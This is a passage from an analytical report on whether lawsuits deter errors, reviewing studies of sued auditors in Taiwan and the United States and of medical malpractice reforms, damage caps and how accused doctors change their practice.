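The evidence for the fall in misses comes from very few cases. Partners warned 17 of the 29 failing clients, compared with the 12 they would have warned at the earlier rate. On the raw figures, this difference is only marginally significant. After Chang adjusts for the clients' finances and other differences, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in forty. But that calculation is fragile because it uses 233 failures to estimate the effects of 17 variables and of each year and industry.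 The finding on false alarms is firmer because it draws on more than 12,000 observations of sued partners' clients.

The outcome of the lawsuit also mattered. Partners whom a trial court had cleared later warned only 2.1% of their surviving clients, so an open claim may have kept them more cautious than necessary. Whole firms also improved, warning 31% of failing clients before the Center first sued them and 46% afterwards. But firms that the Center sued at some point account for 93% of the observations of surviving clients, which leaves very few other firms for comparison.

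### Are careless auditors the ones who get sued?

In Taiwan, partners whom the Center later sued had warned about failing clients just as often as other partners had, but they had also given more false alarms. Chang left out the companies whose accounts led to the lawsuits, so the comparison shows only that these partners were no worse at spotting failures in their other audits.

American evidence also suggests that lawsuits are a poor guide to carelessness. Lennox and Li (2020), in *When Are Audit Firms Sued for Financial Reporting Failures*, examined a large sample of lawsuits alleging that a company's accounts were wrong. Investors rarely sued the auditor, and they were not significantly more likely to do so when the company had restated its accounts. The type of accounting problem and the type of auditor mattered much more. The biggest firms were 7.1% less likely than others to be sued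 alongside the company, but they contributed significantly more to the payout when they were.

Rajgopal and colleagues, by contrast, found that restatements did help to distinguish cases in which the auditor was accused from those in which only the company's managers were. But their test left out lawsuits that judges had dismissed and included cases brought by the SEC. Perhaps investors' lawyers choose defendants rather badly, and judges and regulators then screen out some of the weaker accusations.

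In *Who Got Sued?*, Palmrose (1997) reviewed more than 1,000 lawsuits against about 20 large audit firms. Between 40% and 50% ended with a dismissal or with the auditor paying the plaintiffs nothing. These cases lasted 3.7 years on average, and Palmrose estimated that defending one cost about $3.7 million, so even an auditor who escaped blame could face a large expense.

Palmrose also looked at 655 public companies that went bankrupt between 1972 and 1992. Slightly under 20% of the bankruptcies involved a lawsuit against the auditor. In 46% of those cases, there was evidence of fraud by the client, while SEC enforcement had involved only 1% of the bankrupt companies whose auditors were not sued. Lawsuits were therefore linked much more closely to client fraud than to bankruptcy. That is some help, because an auditor who misses a fraud has missed a real problem, but a careful auditor can also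 miss a well-hidden fraud.

Lawsuits give audit firms less reason to be careful when claims depend less on the quality of the audit, even if firms pay just as much in total. Suppose a claim costs a firm $10 million and half of all audits are careless. If 2% of careless audits and 1% of careful ones lead to a claim, being careful saves the firm an average of $100,000 per audit. If claims instead follow a client's collapse however good the audit was, so that 1.5% of careful and careless audits alike lead to a claim, firms pay the same total but being careful saves them nothing, and they would do better to avoid clients that might collapse.

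### Lawsuits against American auditors have become rare

Honigsberg and colleagues counted 540 auditor defendants in 4,682 federal securities class actions filed between January 1996 and June 2016. The number of defendants peaked in the early 2000s, around the time of the Enron scandal. The number of cases then fell, and payments fell faster.

| Year of filing | Auditor defendants | Resolved cases in which the auditor paid | Known payments by auditors |
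|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–98 | 73 | 77% | $760 million |
| 1999–2001 | 97 | 70% | $876 million |
| 2002–04 | 137 | 60% | $1,375 million |
| 2005–07 | 67 | 54% | $260 million |
| 2008–10 | 86 | 35% | $275 million |
| 2011–13 | 67 | 38% | $21 million |
| 2014–June 2016 | 13 | 33% | $1 million |

Eleven of the cases filed from 2012 onwards were still open, and long cases tend to cost auditors more, so the last two totals are probably too low. Even so, the decline is very large, and better auditing alone doesn't explain it. Honigsberg and colleagues defined a severe restatement as a correction that cut net income by at least 10%. They found that after one of these, shareholders were about 2 percentage points less likely to sue the auditor in 2012–16 than in the decade that ended with the *Janus* ruling.

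The chance of an auditor being sued was low even after a severe restatement. Of 793 severe restatements between 2002 and 2016, only 2% led to a lawsuit against the auditor within a year, compared with 10% for the company's managers. From 2002 to 2015, auditors paid about $1.9 billion to settle the class actions in the study, or roughly 1% of the $179 billion or so they earned in audit fees. That figure excludes legal costs and other kinds of claims.

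More recent counts cover all defendants in accounting cases, so they are only a rough guide to the risk for auditors. According to Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements*, investors filed 34 such cases in 2025, down from 57 in 2024 and the fewest since its records began. Auditors still make some large payments. Bloomberg Law reports that Deloitte agreed in March 2026 to finalise a $34 million settlement over its audits of Scana, which had abandoned a nuclear power project in South Carolina. The settlement took six years to reach and was one of the largest in an auditor class action in a decade.

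In Taiwan, by contrast, auditors or their firms were defendants in 47 of the Center's 54 open cases over false accounts or prospectuses by August 2024, according to Chang. A Taiwanese partner whose client publishes false accounts can expect a lawsuit, while an American firm probably won't face one. Chang's results may therefore be a poor guide to how a lawsuit would affect an American partner.

### What else could explain the improvement?

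Some of the improvement may be a return to the average. Suppose every firm is equally careful and makes serious errors in 5% of its audits over the long run. In a given year, bad luck will push some firms to 8%. If investors sue those firms, their error rate will probably fall back towards 5% the next year, even if nobody works any harder. The firms that investors did not sue will have had better luck than usual, so their error rate will tend to rise.

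Lennox and Li's 2014 study found this combination, with fewer misstatements after a lawsuit and more without one. Luck could also explain the stronger effect at accused offices, since they would have had the worst run of errors. But this explanation works only if the auditors who are sued have made unusually many errors, and Lennox and Li's later study suggests that lawsuits don't target such auditors well. If so, a return to the average can explain less of the improvement.

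The Taiwanese partners are a better test. Before being sued, they warned 41% of failing clients, the same share as partners whom the Center never sued. Afterwards they warned 59%, so they moved away from the average. These figures also leave out the companies behind the lawsuits, whose audits were the most likely to make the partners' earlier record look unusually bad.

A sued firm could also reduce its errors by dropping risky clients. Some Taiwanese partners seem to have stopped auditing, although Chang's results hold for those who carried on. Sued partners' clients did become safer. Before the lawsuit, about 1.3% of their distressed clients failed within a year, compared with about 0.6% afterwards. Much of that fall may be due to timing, because 84 of the 233 failures came in 1999 and 2000, when class actions were new and few partners can have faced one. Having fewer failing clients wouldn't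 in itself make partners better at warning about the failures that remained, unless those were easier to spot.

Pressure from regulators is harder to rule out. Research by Lundstrom and two co-authors, described in the University of Kansas's *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020), found that PCAOB inspection reports of deficient audits led to more lawsuits against the auditor, because the reports strengthened the plaintiffs' case. A firm that improves after such a lawsuit may be responding to the inspectors rather than to the lawsuit. Honigsberg and colleagues add that an enforcement action can be critical to keeping a lawsuit from being dismissed, since investors must set out their case before they can demand the auditor's documents. In Taiwan, the Center often acts after prosecutors have brought criminal charges. To separate the two influences, researchers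 would need to compare lawsuits that followed official criticism with lawsuits that did not.

Damage to a firm's reputation may matter more than the money it pays. Kedia and colleagues found that auditors lost market share after private lawsuits but not after action by the SEC. If sued firms check more carefully because they fear losing more clients, the improvement depends on clients hearing about the lawsuit and caring about it. Losing clients could also improve audits without changing the firm's motivation, because the same staff would have fewer accounts to check.

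## Does malpractice liability reduce medical errors?

Most studies find no sign that a greater threat of lawsuits leads American doctors to make fewer errors. But three of the more careful ones found that the quality of care changed when liability rules did. Hospital patients suffered more avoidable injuries after five states capped damages. Mothers had fewer complications in childbirth after states limited how much one defendant could be made to pay for another's mistakes. In states where care had been poor, it improved once the courts held doctors to a national standard.

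### What the reviews found

For *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues searched several databases for studies published between January 1990 and November 2019 that compared liability risk with the quality of care. They found 37, of which 28 looked only at hospitals. Measures of liability risk included changes in state law, insurance premiums, paid claims, jury awards, a doctor's own claims history and complete immunity from lawsuits. The studies were too different to combine into a single estimate, so the review counts how many found an association between liability risk and quality.

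| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births (such as birth injuries and the newborn's condition) | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures (such as patient safety indicators and patient satisfaction) | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. Of the 55 results, 17 show some association, but Mello and colleagues describe most of that evidence as limited. Luck could explain many of these associations, because a study that runs seven independent tests has a 30% chance of at least one statistically significant result even if liability has no effect.

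In a newer and broader review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence on state laws that limit lawsuits. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce malpractice risk, attract doctors to a state and reduce the use of some kinds of care, without making patients' outcomes worse. The Kentucky Hospital Association supported the research through a grant for studying the financial challenges facing hospitals. Hospitals tend to gain from caps, so the conclusion is worth checking against the studies behind it.

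For care outside obstetrics, the stronger studies in the review have mixed results. Two found fewer accidental deaths (excluding road deaths) after caps on damages. Several found no change in deaths from heart disease, deaths after a hospital stay or admissions that antibiotics could have prevented. One found more deaths from medical or surgical complications, and another found more non-fatal safety incidents. These last two studies measured the outcomes closest to medical error, whereas most accidental deaths have little to do with how carefully a doctor works.

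Courtemanche and Garuccio write that it is difficult, and often subjective, to decide whether a null result (one that shows no statistically significant effect) means that the law had no effect or that the data were too noisy to reveal one. As a compromise, they conclude that a policy helps in "at least some cases" if half the studies of it find a benefit and the other half find no significant effect. By the same rule, caps harm patients in at least some cases, which fits poorly with their summary.

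### Why a null result may hide an effect

Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, and in more than half of them cause and effect could run in either direction. According to Sage and Underhill's accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, 21 of the 37 measured liability risk by the number of claims, their cost or the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so high liability and bad outcomes tend to occur together. If claims also make doctors more careful, the two effects may cancel out. Studies of changes in the law largely avoid this problem.

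Sage and Underhill also think that pooling such different measures may have biased the review towards finding no effect. The review combines subtle legal reforms, which many doctors never hear about, with claims and premiums, which they notice. Doctors seem to learn about liability mainly from rumours, anecdotes and the price of insurance. The criticism is fair, but if doctors don't notice a change in the law, it doesn't deter them, and a null result is the right answer for a legislator considering that change. The result doesn't show how doctors would respond to a threat they understood.

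Deaths are a particularly insensitive measure, because most patients who die in hospital die of their illness. If preventable errors caused one hospital death in 20, and a damage cap led to 12% more of these errors, total deaths would rise by only 0.6%. That would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between states and years. *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?* (Saks and Landsman, 2022) is mostly about the difficulty of designing research that could detect an effect on safety.

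On the other hand, there is good reason to expect the true effect to be small. According to figures in Jotwell, only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid, so roughly one negligent injury in 60 leads to a payment. The earlier example of a reviewer deciding whether to do $2,000 worth of extra checking assumed one in ten. At one in 60, the reviewer's expected gain falls from $200 to about $33.

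Doctors also have reasons other than lawsuits to be careful, such as concern for their patients and pride in their work. Sage and Underhill doubt that a lack of outside pressure is the root cause of most errors, and they warn that financial threats can weaken these motives. They add that liability improves behaviour only if doctors believe that good care keeps them out of court.

### Hospital injuries after damage caps

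The best evidence that the threat of lawsuits prevents errors comes from *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022). This study, mentioned earlier, compared five states with new caps on damages (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) to 26 without. It counted errors with patient safety indicators, which use hospital billing records to identify complications that good care can usually prevent.

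In a working-paper version of their study, which Jotwell reviewed in 2015, Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after states capped malpractice damages. The rise occurred in all five states studied and across a broad range of injuries, but deaths did not noticeably increase. Zabinski and Black suggest that doctors and hospitals made more mistakes, but few serious enough to kill. The increase was gradual, so studies covering only the first year or two after a cap could have missed it.

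A slow decline is consistent with hospitals gradually spending less on safety, but also with something else slowly going wrong in those five states. Zabinski and Black accept that another change in health care or regulation could be responsible. All five states acted between 2003 and 2005, during a national malpractice insurance crisis. Studying five states and finding similar results across different injuries makes a coincidence less likely, but doesn't rule out a shared cause.

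Another difficulty is that billing records miss many injuries, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge. This has little effect on a comparison over time if the share missed stays the same. But a cap on damages might make staff less afraid to record complications, which would raise the measured injury rate even if care had not changed. The increase is large enough that fuller recording is unlikely to explain all of it, though it could explain some.

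The result shows less care after the threat of liability weakened. A stronger threat may not produce an equal improvement, because hospitals may find it easier to let safety work lapse than to build it up.

### Making defendants pay for their own mistakes

Limiting joint and several liability may have the opposite effect from a cap. In *First Do No Harm?* (2006, revised and published in 2008), Currie and MacLeod argue that this reform ties each defendant's costs more closely to their own conduct. The laws they studied generally stopped a patient from collecting full damages from a defendant who was less than half to blame.

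Making each party pay only for its own errors could improve care. Suppose an obstetrician's errors lead to expected claims of $40,000 a year, and errors by hospital staff lead to another $40,000. If each party pays half of the other's claims, the obstetrician pays $20,000 for personal errors and $20,000 for the hospital's, so halving the personal errors saves the obstetrician $10,000. If each party pays only for its own errors, the obstetrician still pays $40,000 in total, but halving the personal errors saves $20,000. A cap that halved every award would cut that saving back to $10,000.

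The model includes losses that insurance doesn't cover, such as damage to a doctor's reputation, since hospitals can look up any malpractice payment in a national database. A lawsuit that correctly identifies the person at fault is stronger evidence about that person's competence, so it should do more harm to their reputation.

Currie and MacLeod tested the argument on millions of American births between 1989 and 2001. They estimated the following changes:

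| Outcome | After a cap on pain-and-suffering damages | After a limit on joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable complications of labour and delivery | up 6% | down 13% |
| Caesarean sections | up about 5% | down about 7% |
| Complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as a breech birth | no effect | no effect |
| Low scores on a standard test of the newborn's condition | no effect | no effect |

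The third row, which covers complications that doctors can't prevent, is an important check on other explanations. If hospitals in the states that changed their laws had begun to admit sicker mothers, or to fill in birth certificates more thoroughly, these complications should have changed too.

Another check uses differences in when legal changes apply. A new reform covers only later injuries, so doctors have no reason to react before it takes effect. But when a court strikes a reform down, the old rule can apply to injuries that happened while the reform was in force, so a doctor who expects the ruling has a reason to change early. Currie and MacLeod found no early reaction to new reforms, but preventable complications rose in the year before courts struck down limits on joint and several liability. This rise counts as an early reaction only if someone in the delivery room expected the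 ruling. Hospital lawyers or insurers may have warned them, but doctors' poor knowledge of the law makes this explanation less convincing.

The finding on caesareans has not held up well. Cano-Urbina and Montanera (2017), in *Do Tort Reforms Impact the Incidence of Birth by Cesarean Section?*, re-examined births in 24 states over the same years and found that the earlier result depended on an unstated assumption about births with no recorded method of delivery. When they used only the 98.4% of births with a confirmed method, the effects were no longer significant. The missing 1.6% is large enough to matter because a 5% rise in caesareans is only about one extra operation per hundred births.

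Cano-Urbina and Montanera argue in *The Differential Effects of Malpractice Reform* (2023) that an average can conceal opposite reactions. In their model, weaker liability reduces spending on patients with good access to care and increases it for those with poor access. Courtemanche and Garuccio report this pattern for caesareans after caps on damages, with the rate falling among women who had received timely prenatal care and rising among those who had received it late or not at all.

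The finding on complications matters more for the question of errors, and the part about joint and several liability is fairly secure. Complications still fell after limits on this liability when Currie and MacLeod left out each of the largest states in turn. The rise in complications after damage caps became less certain when they left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Iizuka's later study of injuries during delivery, which Courtemanche and Garuccio include in their review, also found fewer injuries after joint and several liability reforms and no change after caps on damages for pain and suffering. Across the obstetric studies in the review, joint and several liability reforms improved quality in six results, made no difference in three and never made it worse. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that the reforms also improved care outside obstetrics, but their review lists no evidence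 of this.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod found a similar pattern outside medicine, with accidental death rates falling in US states that reformed joint and several liability. This supports the idea that people take more care when they expect to pay for their own mistakes, but the evidence is weak because many other things affect accidental deaths.

Economic theory doesn't guarantee this result. Under joint and several liability, a defendant who pays the whole award can usually sue the others for their shares. If these suits were cheap and reliable, each defendant would pay for their own errors under either rule, and the reform would change nothing. Other economists have shown that joint and several liability can strengthen or weaken the incentive to take care, depending on what each party knows. Currie and MacLeod assume that costs spill over from one defendant to another, but have no direct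 measure of how much.

Sage and Underhill would make the hospital pay instead of the individual doctor. Most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups, and decades of research have traced many errors to how an organisation works rather than to one person's inattention. Mello and colleagues also favour this approach. Both this proposal and Currie and MacLeod's aim to charge whoever could have prevented the injury, though the two may seem to conflict. If a nurse and a doctor confuse two drugs because the hospital stores them side by side, the hospital is in the best position to fix the problem.

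### Treating patients who cannot sue

A cap on damages only weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, studied a setting in which some patients could not sue at all. Active-duty members of the American armed forces could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their family members could. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital could also sue.

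When the military closed a hospital on a base, service members and their families both had to go elsewhere. The families could sue their doctors before and after the move, but the service members could sue only once they were treated at a civilian hospital. Comparing how treatment changed for the two groups therefore separates the effect of the legal threat from other differences between military and civilian hospitals.

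Frakes and Gruber estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital inpatients by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They call this evidence "suggestive". If they're right, some of the care doctors provide under threat of a lawsuit does patients no measurable good. In their later study of births in the same system, which Courtemanche and Garuccio summarise, immunity led to more caesareans but again had no detectable effect on outcomes.

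This finding is a serious problem for the view that lawsuits prevent many errors, since removing the threat altogether should have a larger effect than capping damages. But harm is hard to detect in this setting. Service members are mostly young and fit, so few die or suffer serious complications in hospital, and small changes in care may not show up in those outcomes. The same military doctors also treated family members who could sue. If they followed the same safety routines for everyone, service members would have benefited from the legal threat even though they couldn't sue. The finding shows that doctors don't become noticeably careless with the particular patients who can't sue, but it is weaker evidence about how doctors would behave in a hospital where no patient can.

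### What damage caps can test

Many critics of this research argue that a cap barely changes what doctors fear. It limits the size of an award, which the insurer usually pays, but not the personal burden of being sued. On this view, studies of caps were never likely to find much effect.

Caps on compensation for pain and suffering do seem to reduce the number of lawsuits. This compensation generally makes up more than half of a malpractice award, so a cap gives lawyers who earn a share of the award less reason to take a case. In the stronger studies, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten results showing that caps or general reforms reduced malpractice risk, three showing no effect and none showing an increase. Those counts combine results on claims, premiums and doctors' perceptions of risk. The evidence on perceptions is thin and mixed, so a cap may reduce the actual threat without making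 doctors feel much safer.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014; final version 2016) raise the more fundamental objection that courts usually judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the size of awards hardly matters to a doctor who follows custom. Suppose 60 in every 100 patients would benefit from a test, but local doctors order it for only 40. A doctor who does the same is not negligent. Halving awards gives that doctor no reason to test fewer patients, and doubling them gives little reason to test more.

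In practice, courts may misjudge the custom, so a nervous doctor might test 45 patients to be safe. A cap on awards could remove those five extra tests. But if the law required doctors to test all 60, a doctor who stopped at 40 could face claims from the other 20. Frakes and Jena therefore expected a change in the standard to have a much larger effect than a change in the award.

They tested this with two kinds of legal change, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005. The first was damage caps, which states mostly adopted during the 1980s. The second was the end of the "locality rule", under which courts compared doctors only with others in the same area. About 14 states switched to a national standard during those years. The switch raised the legal standard for doctors in states where care was worse than average and lowered it in states where care was better.

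Frakes and Jena also looked well beyond childbirth, since obstetricians make up less than 3% of American doctors. All the measures in this table are of bad outcomes, so a negative number is an improvement:

| Outcome | After a damage cap (upper end of the 95% margin of error) | After a national standard, in states that began worse than average | After a national standard, in states that began better than average |
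|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% (+6.6%) | −8% to −9% | +5% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% (+4.9%) | −22% to −47% | −1% |
| Severe tears during childbirth | −2.2% (+5.7%) | −13% to −29% | −4% |
| Preventable complications of childbirth | −1.2% (+6.9%) | −40% to −42% | +11% |

The ranges in the third column show how much the estimates changed when Frakes and Jena adjusted for other differences between states. Cancer screening rates did not change noticeably after states adopted caps either.

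These results rule out a large decline in quality after a typical cap, but not a small one. The 0.6% rise in deaths in the earlier example would be well within the margin of error. The results are much weaker evidence about the effects of removing liability altogether. When Frakes and Jena measured each cap by how much it would reduce an average verdict, they could not rule out a 17% rise in hospital deaths, or a one-third rise in severe tears, if a law eliminated verdicts entirely.

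The improvements after the switch to a national standard are much larger, perhaps suspiciously so. A state's rate of preventable complications typically differed from the national rate by about 20%, so a 40% fall would normally take a lagging state well below the national rate. Frakes and Jena say the gaps were substantially wider in the early years among states that still had the locality rule, which makes the estimate more plausible. But there are only about 14 states to split into those that began above and below average, so each group has only a handful.

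States with unusually bad records would also tend to improve without any change in the law, because bad records are partly bad luck. Two findings count against this as the explanation for their improvement. These states were not catching up before they changed their standard. The states with the best records also mostly did not get worse by a similar amount, as they should have if the results were only a return to the average. Their complications rose by 11%, but most of the increase in their hospital deaths came before the legal change.

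Frakes and Jena think the one-sided pattern may mean that doctors responded to information rather than fear of lawsuits. Doctors in lagging states could have learned from a national standard that others were getting better results with different methods. Doctors who already used those methods would have had no reason to abandon them when the law required less. This would also explain why care did not deteriorate when states later adopted caps on awards, since doctors would keep using what they had learned.

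If that's right, the study is better evidence for clear standards than for the threat of damages. But each may depend on the other. Doctors might have paid much less attention to national practice if nobody could sue them for ignoring it, and no study here compares a new legal standard with the same advice given without legal force.

### The 2024 standard of care

American courts may soon provide another test. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, approved a new statement of the law on medical malpractice. Its statements are not binding, but state courts often adopt them.

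Under the traditional rule, a doctor who follows the profession's customary practice is generally not found negligent. Under the new statement, the test is whether the doctor provided the care, skill and knowledge that similar practitioners would regard as competent in the circumstances. Custom still counts as evidence, but a jury may find that a common practice is not good enough. Either side can also cite evidence-based guidelines, which set out what research suggests doctors should do.

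Frakes and Jena's results support this kind of change. In the example of the test that 60 patients need and 40 receive, a patient could now argue that the local or even the national custom was incompetent. Where ordinary practice lags behind the research, the law would require doctors to do more than they already do, which no damage cap can achieve.

The improvement may be smaller than the one in the 1980s and 1990s, though. The old reform replaced one custom with another, so a doctor could find out what the law required by looking at how doctors elsewhere worked. It is harder to tell what counts as "competent" care, especially when guidelines conflict. Doctors who are unsure what a jury will expect may order more of everything, as the nervous doctor in the example did. Doctors today can also look up national guidelines in seconds. If the earlier improvement came mainly from learning about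 better methods, they would learn less from a change in the law now.

State courts will probably adopt the new standard at different times, and some may reject it. Researchers could then compare states much as Frakes and Jena did. Surveying doctors before and after each change could also help show whether those who improved had feared a lawsuit or had learned of a better treatment.

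## How do doctors change after they are accused?

Doctors may not know about a new damage cap, but they almost certainly know when a patient's lawyer has written to them, so studies of individual accusations avoid a weakness of the research on caps. These studies mostly find that doctors react. Emergency doctors in Florida saw fewer patients after an accusation, and treating each one cost more, but the study could not measure how patients fared. Accused doctors in a Chinese city turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, but their patients did no better as a result.

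An accusation has an exact date, which researchers can find in insurance records. A patient has to suspect an error, find a lawyer and decide to go ahead, so the date depends little on how the doctor is working at the time. If the doctor's work changes suddenly when the claim arrives, the claim is the likely cause. This comparison tests specific deterrence, the effect of a claim on the accused doctor, so it can't show how far the threat of a claim keeps other doctors careful.

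### Emergency doctors in Florida

In *How Do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?*, Carroll, Cutler and Jena (2021, revised 2024) studied about 2,700 emergency specialists in Florida and the 43 million visits they oversaw between 2005 and 2013. A quarter of these doctors faced a malpractice claim in that time. Patients rarely choose their emergency doctor, so if a doctor sees fewer of them, it is unlikely to be because patients stayed away. The main analysis compares 295 accused doctors with 414 similar doctors who had no claim in those years, over the two years before and after each accusation.

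The accused doctors discharged 8.7% fewer patients, or 72 fewer every three months. This is equivalent to working five fewer shifts out of about 48, or seeing one or two fewer patients per shift. Almost none left emergency work, but they became 5% less likely to work at the hospital where the alleged error happened. The cost of treating each patient rose by 5.1%, partly because the doctors ordered more scans and laboratory tests.

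The records leave out patients admitted to the same hospital, so a doctor who began admitting every doubtful case would seem to see fewer people. This probably explains little of the fall, because the doctors also saw fewer patients with sprains and minor cuts, whom hospitals seldom admit. Carroll and colleagues can't tell whether the doctors asked for fewer shifts or the hospitals offered them fewer.

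A smaller study, *Emergency Physician Practice Changes After Being Named in a Malpractice Claim* (2020), found no significant change in how intensively or how quickly 65 accused doctors treated their patients. It followed doctors for a shorter time and could not adjust for each patient's condition. When Carroll and colleagues analysed their own data in a similar way, their estimated rise in treatment intensity shrank from 5% to an insignificant 0.8%. The difference in method largely explains why the studies disagree, but it also means that the 5% estimate depends on the method used. Carroll and colleagues' original method seems better because it allows for differences between patients.

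In the smaller study, the accused doctors' patient satisfaction scores did rise, by 6.5 percentile ranks overall and by 10.5 among those accused of missing a diagnosis. Doctors who listen more may diagnose better, but a friendlier manner can also prevent complaints even when doctors make just as many errors.

### Did the doctors learn from their mistakes?

After an accusation, costs rose by 6.1% for patients whose condition resembled the accuser's and by 5.4% for everyone else, a difference well within the margin of error. If the extra tests were correcting a weakness that the accusation had exposed, costs should have risen more for the similar patients. In one of the Florida claims, for example, a doctor diagnosed a migraine and sent the patient home, and about nine days later the patient turned out to have a brain haemorrhage. A doctor who learned from that case should investigate headaches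 more thoroughly and treat sprained ankles as before.

Doctors should also learn more from a claim that reveals a real mistake than from one that doesn't. Payment is a rough guide to whether a claim had merit. Carroll and colleagues cite an estimate that 73% of claims with merit end in compensation, compared with 28% of those without. Yet patient numbers fell by 8.9% after claims that ended without payment and by 8.1% after claims that ended with a large payment. Costs rose by 5.7% even when the patient received nothing.

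The comparison of paid and unpaid claims is less persuasive than it looks. The estimates for each group are imprecise. Also, 72% of the claims led to a lawsuit, and those took nearly three years on average to end, but the study followed doctors for only two years after the accusation. Many doctors had therefore changed how they worked before they knew whether anyone would pay. Still, a doctor can often judge from the patient's notes whether a complaint is fair, so learning ought to have produced some difference between the two groups.

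These results suggest that doctors didn't just correct a particular error, but they may have learned a more general lesson. A doctor who missed a haemorrhage through haste might sensibly slow down with every patient, and so see fewer patients and do more for each, as these doctors did. To settle this, researchers would need to know whether the doctors went on to miss fewer serious conditions.

The study has data on three kinds of scan. Head scans for uncomplicated headaches, which rarely help the patient, rose by 2.2 percentage points from about 42%, although the rise seems to have begun before the accusations. Scans for simple back pain, which are also of little use, did not change significantly. Neither did chest scans for patients with cancer or chronic lung disease who had chest pain or were short of breath, which are valuable in such cases. So there is no sign that doctors directed the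 extra testing to the patients who needed it most.

### Lawsuits against Chinese hospitals

*Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) links health insurance records from a Chinese city to malpractice lawsuits, and covers patients' outcomes as well as their treatment. After a lawsuit, doctors rejected high-risk patients, performed fewer operations and used more diagnostic tests and traditional Chinese medicine. Patients' outcomes did not improve, which is discouraging because turning away the riskiest patients can make results look better even if care stays the same.

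The evidence that patients were harmed is less certain. The first version of the paper, *Fear and Risk Perception* (2025), linked the changes to worse outcomes and found that doctors returned to their old habits within eight weeks. The revised version concludes only that outcomes did not improve, and it reports a return to old habits within ten weeks.

Doctors in departments that the lawsuit did not name also reacted, and they reacted more strongly if their department did similar work to the accused one. The reaction lasted no more than ten weeks, which is probably too short for them to have learned a lesson about treatment from the case. Fang and colleagues think the lawsuit was more vivid to doctors who could imagine themselves in the same position. Doctors at hospitals with many earlier lawsuits reacted as strongly as those at hospitals with few, although they could have learned little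 about their risk from one more lawsuit.

In Florida the changes lasted for at least two years. The doctors there faced claims themselves, and most of those claims stayed open for a long time, whereas the Chinese results include colleagues who had not been accused. Florida doctors whose claims ended early also cut their patient numbers sharply at first, but the numbers then recovered. Perhaps doctors stay cautious for roughly as long as they feel personally at risk.

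Kim and Li (2024) come closer to measuring diligence in *Impact of Medical Litigation on Diagnostic Tests in Hospitals*, because they counted what the extra tests found. In Shenzhen, the number of MRI scans that found nothing wrong rose by 36% after a lawsuit, while the number that found a problem did not change significantly. If doctors had been catching conditions they used to miss, the number of scans that found a problem should have risen too. Taiwanese audit partners, by contrast, seemed to get better at identifying failing clients after a lawsuit without raising more false alarms.

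The extra scans in Shenzhen could still have led to a few useful discoveries. Hospitals there averaged about 300 negative scans and more than 3,000 positive ones every three months, so a 36% rise in negative scans means roughly 110 more of them. If the extra scanning also found a dozen serious conditions, it might have been worthwhile for those patients, but a dozen would be too few to detect among thousands of positive results.

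The Chinese studies differ on whether the verdict matters. Kim and Li found that negative scans rose by 81% at hospitals that lost in court but did not rise significantly at those that won. Fang and colleagues found that doctors reacted similarly whether their hospital won or lost. One possible explanation is that hospitals pay the compensation, so managers may encourage more testing after an expensive defeat even if doctors find winning and losing equally unpleasant. But part of Kim and Li's analysis included only 21 hospitals, so the difference may not be reliable.

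### How loosely claims follow negligence

Fear of an accusation would be a better incentive if careless doctors faced far more claims than careful ones. In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) compared malpractice claims in New York with doctors' reviews of more than 30,000 hospital records, and found that only 1.53% of patients injured by negligence made a claim.

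The researchers estimated that there were 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims across the state, or 7.6 injuries for every claim. That ratio makes the system look more accurate than it was, because most of the claims they examined did not involve a negligent injury. If 1.53% of negligent injuries led to claims, they would account for only about 420 of the 3,570. The figures are old, but researchers still rely on them.

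Many claims also bring the patient no money. Carroll and colleagues put the share at about 40%, whereas Studdert, Spittal and colleagues (2019), in *Changes in Practice among Physicians with Malpractice Claims*, put it at about 70%. The estimates may differ because the sources count different numbers of abandoned claims. Florida's records, for example, leave out most unpaid claims that cost the insurer less than $5,000. Decisions about payment seem to separate good claims from bad ones better than patients' decisions to complain do, but the Florida doctors had often changed their behaviour before anyone decided whether to pay.

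Accusations are also slow to arrive. In Florida they came an average of five quarters after the injury, and by then a typical accused doctor had discharged about 4,000 other patients. Emergency doctors often don't know they have harmed someone until they are accused, since many injuries show up only after the patient has gone home.

When a claim succeeds, the doctor's insurer usually pays, and hospitals usually pay the premiums of the doctors who work in them. Insurers have traditionally set a doctor's premiums without considering claims against that doctor, although those in Massachusetts seem to have begun giving more weight to individual risk.

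Paid claims are concentrated among fewer doctors than chance would explain. Studdert and colleagues examined the records of 480,894 American doctors aged 35 to 65. Between 2003 and 2015, 89% of them had no paid claims, while the 2.3% with two or more accounted for 38.9% of all paid claims. If the same number of claims had been spread randomly, only about 0.9% of doctors would have had two or more, and probably none would have had five, but 449 doctors had at least five. Some of this concentration reflects specialty, since surgeons attract more claims than most. A long record therefore doesn't prove that a doctor is careless, but hospitals and insurers could still treat it as a warning.

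### What an accusation costs the doctor

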